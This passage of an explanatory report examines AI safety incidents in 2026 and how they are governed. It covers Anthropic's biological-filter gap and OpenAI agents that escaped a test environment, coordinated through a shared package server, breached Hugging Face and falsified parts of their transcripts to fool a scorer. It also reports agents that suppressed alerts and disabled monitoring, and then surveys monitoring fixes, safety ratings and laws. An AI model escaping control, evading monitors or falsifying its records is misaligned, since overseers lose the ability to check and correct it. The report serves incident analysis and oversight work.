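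A setting intended only for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging that could have revealed the problem, so nobody could find these conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors hired the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job testing its models through one of them.

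The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had assumed that the filters covered all the relevant traffic when it set this rating, which it later raised to low.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations on subjects that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

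The search is somewhat credible because it found hundreds of deliberate tests, but the share of such tests it missed would be a better measure. The number of exchanges is less reassuring than it looks because one attacker could account for thousands of them. The relevant sample is the 50,000 people. By the rule of three, even a perfect search that found no attacker among them would show only that fewer than about 1 in 17,000 people hired this way would try to misuse the model.

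This case resembles the generator that was broken for a month. Suppose that someone would try to exploit such a gap once in 100 years, and that an attempt would have a 1-in-50 chance of leading to a catastrophe despite the difficulty of the laboratory work. Over eleven months, the added risk would be

0.01 × 11/12 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00018

or about 1 in 5,500. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a gap can matter even if nobody used it. It also shows why the length of the gap matters, since finding it after one month would have cut the added risk by a factor of eleven.

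Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain undetected. One such problem on the same platforms came to light in April 2026, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The key gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access the day it received the tip.

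### Failures of prediction and failures of engineering

Some of these failures were mistakes about what a model could or would do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company wasn't monitoring the internal research model because it had underestimated the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, quotes him saying that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". Anthropic likewise failed to predict how far Mythos 5 would go to complete an exercise.

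Many of the others were failures of ordinary engineering and management. Staff could have discovered that a test machine had internet access by trying to reach the internet from it before each exercise. They could have discovered that a filter was switched off by sending a harmless request designed to trigger it through every route into the model. Neither check required a theory of AI behaviour. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same password for the package server, which made it easier for agents to communicate with each other through it.

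These two kinds of failure need different remedies. A company can find a missing filter through routine checks, which it can repeat every day. To guard against a wrong prediction, it needs a safety margin, such as monitoring even the models that seem unlikely to cause trouble.

The distinction isn't always clear. A package server that is secure enough for human programmers may not be secure enough for thousands of persistent agents that can find unknown flaws, so engineers have to predict who will attack it. A failure can also change from one kind to another. In early May, it may have been reasonable for OpenAI not to predict that its agents would cooperate through a shared server. By the end of June, staff had seen them do it, and the problem became that people who had the information either judged it unimportant or didn't pass it to those who could have acted on it. Much the same happened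 between the Davis-Besse incident and the Three Mile Island accident.

### How OpenAI changed its practice

After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the broader slowdown. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It paused its largest planned run for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

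OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Simple detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. For models at least as capable as Sol, the monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. After finding that it couldn't rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of that model with tools.

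The monitoring takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The extra computing power is substantial but seems reasonable, given that the monitoring could have prevented the breach.

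A replay shows only that the system can catch an incident its designers already know about. The system got a better test in September, when a model in training took advantage of a configuration error and reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring worked, but the isolation had failed again, about two months after the first incident.

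OpenAI also based a test of its models' behaviour on the incident. Testers gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that has learned to avoid one kind of misconduct may still engage in another.

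On August 18, OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company told reporters that the changes were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in and that it was raising its standards as models became more capable. But the break-in had exposed a weakness in the framework, which concentrated on models that OpenAI planned to release or had rated Critical. The model mainly responsible for the break-in did not fall into either category.

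By early December, OpenAI had apparently not published the new version. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 29 update was to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, describes many of the new practices. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It has also begun writing safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

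These practices go well beyond the April 2025 framework. Until OpenAI adds them to a new version, outsiders have no complete set of rules for checking a particular decision, and the company can more easily drop a practice that becomes inconvenient. That could happen, because the precautions can put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. At the end of November, its leaders cited a pause in training and testing their most capable models as a safety decision that had hurt them competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They made the decision without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

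### What incidents reveal and what they miss

Incidents can reveal paths to harm that nobody had put in a threat model. Before July, a list of possible failures at OpenAI might have included an agent escaping from its test environment, but probably not hundreds of agents organising themselves on a package server to defeat an imaginary check. The details of an incident also show which barriers fail together, which is difficult to predict.

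There may be other incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic looked for its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and it found the fourth because METR needed transcripts. A company with no reported incidents may have safer models or may not have searched. Comparing companies by their incident counts can therefore make a company look more dangerous because it searched more carefully.

It is also hard to turn the count into a rate. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500, but many of those runs may have had no open internet connection. The rate should be calculated only from runs in which Claude could have broken into a real system, and that rate could be far higher.

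Companies also choose what to disclose. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its filter gap. Outside investigators face a related problem, because a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting them back. METR says this concern affected how it drafted and edited some of its report on OpenAI, although it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. US nuclear plants, by contrast, must report significant events to the regulator, so precursor analysts don't depend on an operator's willingness to admit a mistake.

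Even a complete record of small incidents might be a poor guide to the largest ones. Precursor analysis works well for reactors because minor events and meltdowns involve the same valves, pumps and generators. The break-ins of 2026 came from models trying too hard to pass tests. They help in assessing similar dangers, such as a more capable model escaping control or attacking essential systems, but they are of little use in judging whether a terrorist could make a pathogen with a model's help. The filter gap is more relevant to that danger, but as far as Anthropic knows, no terrorist tried to use it.

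Future incidents may also be harder to detect. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Agents in that incident researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and they succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The falsifications were small, and the agents were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. They also described their attempts openly in their written reasoning, which made the falsifications much easier to find.

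## Comparisons across companies and legal duties

Outsiders learn about risk assessments and incidents mostly from the few companies that choose to publish them. To compare more companies, researchers grade their written commitments and, where they can, their conduct. Since January 2026, laws have also required some of this information.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades the twelve companies that published a safety framework after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It uses 65 criteria based on Campos and colleagues' risk-management method, divided into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the work. One criterion is whether the company has said how much risk it will accept.

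A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% or 50% for partial coverage, and 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly complete coverage. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored the fourth, governance, then two colleagues checked all 780 scores. Criteria have different weights within a group, but the four groups count equally. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups, so its overall score is the average, 34%.

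Anthropic ranked first, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The gap between the top two means very little. An average criterion is worth 1/65 of the total, so raising one score from 50% to 75% adds about 0.4 percentage points. Three such changes would put OpenAI ahead.

Risk identification is the group of criteria closest to the daily work of an extreme risk function. The median score was 16%, and scores ranged from 7% (Cohere, Microsoft and Naver) to 32% (OpenAI). No company scored above 10% for using open-ended testing to find kinds of danger it hadn't already listed. That result slightly exaggerates the gap, because Meta and Cohere each scored 50% on a separate criterion about looking for new risks after release. Meta, for instance, plans periodic workshops on threat models, though it doesn't say how often.

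None of the twelve companies published a probability or a severity score for any of its threat models. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but doesn't connect the ratings to specific ways the harms could happen. NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but doesn't seem to apply it to particular scenarios. xAI came closest to publishing a full threat model, listing five steps in using AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Without probabilities, outsiders can't check whether a company is prioritising the right dangers. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

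A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So competitors have already shown that many of the missing commitments are feasible.

SaferAI chose the standard itself, and two of the people who developed it, Campos and Papadatos, also worked on the study. SaferAI also discloses that it contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The study publishes the reasons for all 780 scores, which helps because a company that thinks it deserved 50% instead of 25% can point to the passage in dispute.

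### Commitments and practice

A study of documents can show what a company has committed to and where it has left itself room to deviate, but not whether it keeps its commitments. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for doing so. An earlier draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds, which xAI left out of the final version. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

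Ratings can also understate what a company does. Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but SaferAI gave it no credit because the practice wasn't in Anthropic's framework and might have ended. The researchers also scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company can therefore earn a high score for setting a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

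Anthropic's biological filters show how far a company's practice can differ from its documents. SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and in that same month the filters stopped covering the contractors' platforms. Anthropic got the highest score of any company for risk treatment, and it would have got the same score if the filters had still covered those platforms.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

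The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to cover conduct as well. The institute is a non-profit organisation that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to June 3 and the companies' answers to a survey. Five of the nine are also in SaferAI's study:

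| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk identification | Index, overall | Index, risk assessment | Index, safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | C | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | F | D− | D |

SaferAI and the index both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI gave Meta credit for explicit commitments on threat modelling and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index also counts things outside a company's framework, such as safety research.

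xAI's results differ most. It matched Google DeepMind on SaferAI's measure of risk identification, largely because of its five-step weapons scenario. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about release. A well-described threat model is of little use if nobody has to act on it.

The index is harder to check than SaferAI's study. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone agreed or that some gave a B and others a D. Some of the experts are also outspoken critics of the industry. David Krueger, for example, calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

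Even informed experts can miss an important weakness. The experts placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its use of outside testers. Days after the index came out, models in one of those tests attacked Hugging Face. A company can test broadly without having a secure test environment. The index came close to the problem when it advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before, rather than after, that use becomes widespread.

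### What carries over from other industries

The low scores SaferAI gave companies have more than one cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes problems that scientists haven't solved, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where people agree on the answer but companies haven't implemented it. More research would help with the first kind, but solving the last kind requires pressure on companies.

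Many of the governance failings seem fixable without new science. A bank has a chief risk officer who can challenge the people making the loans, and an AI company could appoint one too. Yet SaferAI gave eight of the twelve companies 0% on whether they have such an executive, and seven got 0% on internal audit. A company that adopted the best existing practices would score 75% in governance and 39% in risk analysis, where good methods are scarcer.

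Some engineering rules also apply to AI companies. Ziosi and colleagues cite a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Aircraft designers apply a similar rule by checking what would happen if each part of an aircraft's systems failed. An AI company could do the same with its safeguards. At Anthropic, such a review might well have found the one setting that could turn off both the biological filters and the logging on the contractors' platforms.

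Other methods depend on knowing what the product is for. Safety standards usually begin by describing its intended use, operating conditions and foreseeable misuse. An aircraft manufacturer can specify a range of speeds, altitudes and weights, and test the aircraft at the limits of that range. A developer of general-purpose AI can't set such limits, because what a model can do depends on the prompts, the tools people connect to it and the systems they build around it. Existing standards for AI risk management don't solve this problem, because they were written mostly for narrow AI systems.

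Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area with few listed problems isn't necessarily in good shape, because researchers may not yet understand it well enough to say what the problems are.

### Who must assess what

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment at any time. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. If Anthropic is right that a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace, that supports rules that bind every developer at once.

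Four sets of rules and commitments now bear directly on the extreme risk function. They stood as follows in early December 2026:

| | Who is covered | What they must assess | Who sees the results | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Catastrophic risk from released models and from internal use | The public sees summaries for released models; the state's emergency office sees summaries for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
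| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same | The public, and an office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks | Systemic risks | The EU's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
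| White House accord, with deadlines of December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | Six companies that signed it | Whether models behave as intended in critical areas | Each company's board and an outside auditor | No legal penalty |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the methods. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it might comply by explaining that it seldom uses them.

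The duty to follow the framework turns a company's promises into legal obligations. This gives outsiders a way to enforce them, but also gives the company a reason to promise less. A regulator can't easily show that a company broke a commitment to do something "as appropriate", and SaferAI notes that it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance document as well as a voluntary policy. If a court treats only the compliance document as the legal framework, a company could break its voluntary policy without breaking this part of the law. SaferAI considered Anthropic's voluntary policy more comprehensive than its compliance document.

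New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's law but requires more detail. Large developers must also register with the state and help pay for the new office that will supervise them. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened its registration portal and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17.

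In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice. A signatory has to give the AI Office a framework that meets risk-management criteria, some similar to SaferAI's. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the adopted text allowed the European Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

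### Internal use

Both state laws cover models that a company uses but doesn't sell. This is a substantial change because some of the most worrying models of 2026 were internal, including the research model that OpenAI never meant to release and Anthropic's Model 2. California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, the regulator must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

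The summaries are confidential and exempt from disclosure under both states' public-records laws. Companies may therefore be more candid, but outside researchers can't check their reasoning as METR did with Anthropic's published reports. The duty applies to "any assessment", so a model that staff never assessed might not appear in the summaries. Regulators could find some of these omissions by comparing the summaries with the published framework, which must explain how the company assesses internal use.

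### Reporting incidents

In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, and in both states the limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require someone to have been hurt or a catastrophic risk to have materialised. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

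It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so the fourth kind is the only likely match. The agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but mostly to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether a scorer counts as monitoring. Anthropic's eleven months without biological filters would almost certainly not qualify, since no model deceived anyone and the company found no clearly concerning misuse.

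The definition therefore leaves out many of the events an extreme risk function could learn most from. State officials who mostly receive reports after people have been hurt will have far fewer precursors to study than nuclear regulators do.

Short deadlines also do little about slow detection. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering its own involvement, but it had missed warnings since May. New York's rule is slightly better because the 72 hours begin as soon as the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical incident has happened. A company whose staff had seen the warning signs but misjudged them could have trouble arguing that the 72 hours hadn't begun.

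### Penalties and the case against OpenAI

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for most of these duties. It is a far smaller share for the largest developers. The European fine rises with revenue, so a developer with revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million.

General laws may be a greater threat to developers. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state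 accuses OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law by misleading people about its safety testing, and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order the company to develop and test its models safely. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from these practices.

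OpenAI replied that the state appears to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's disclosures show that other laboratories had similar failures, but that doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. The court hasn't yet tested the state's allegations. If the state wins, a judge could set a standard for secure testing that SB 53 doesn't contain.

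The case could also make companies more reluctant to publish. Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October report that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that shorter reports carry less legal risk. SB 53 offers some protection, because its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. But that exception covers only SB 53's own ban, and the state is also suing under broader laws.

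### Outside audits and the White House accord

Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required a yearly independent audit. The final text calls for developers to describe how they use third parties. New York has instead set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the regulator review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits of safety compliance from the start of 2027.

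At the federal level, companies have made only voluntary commitments. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits the companies to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. The accord also provides for outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the approach "self-policing", and according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, he called the agreement "morally binding".

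The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

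The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The standards are also internal, so two companies could pass their audits while meeting very different requirements. An auditor could still check things that can't be learned from documents, such as whether filters are running or a test machine is connected to the internet. How useful the findings are to outsiders depends on whether the auditor can publish them. SaferAI scored all twelve companies 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

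The state laws may also not last in their present form. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Some members of Congress have since proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. A federal task force is reviewing how companies report breaches and jailbreaks to the government, and its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.
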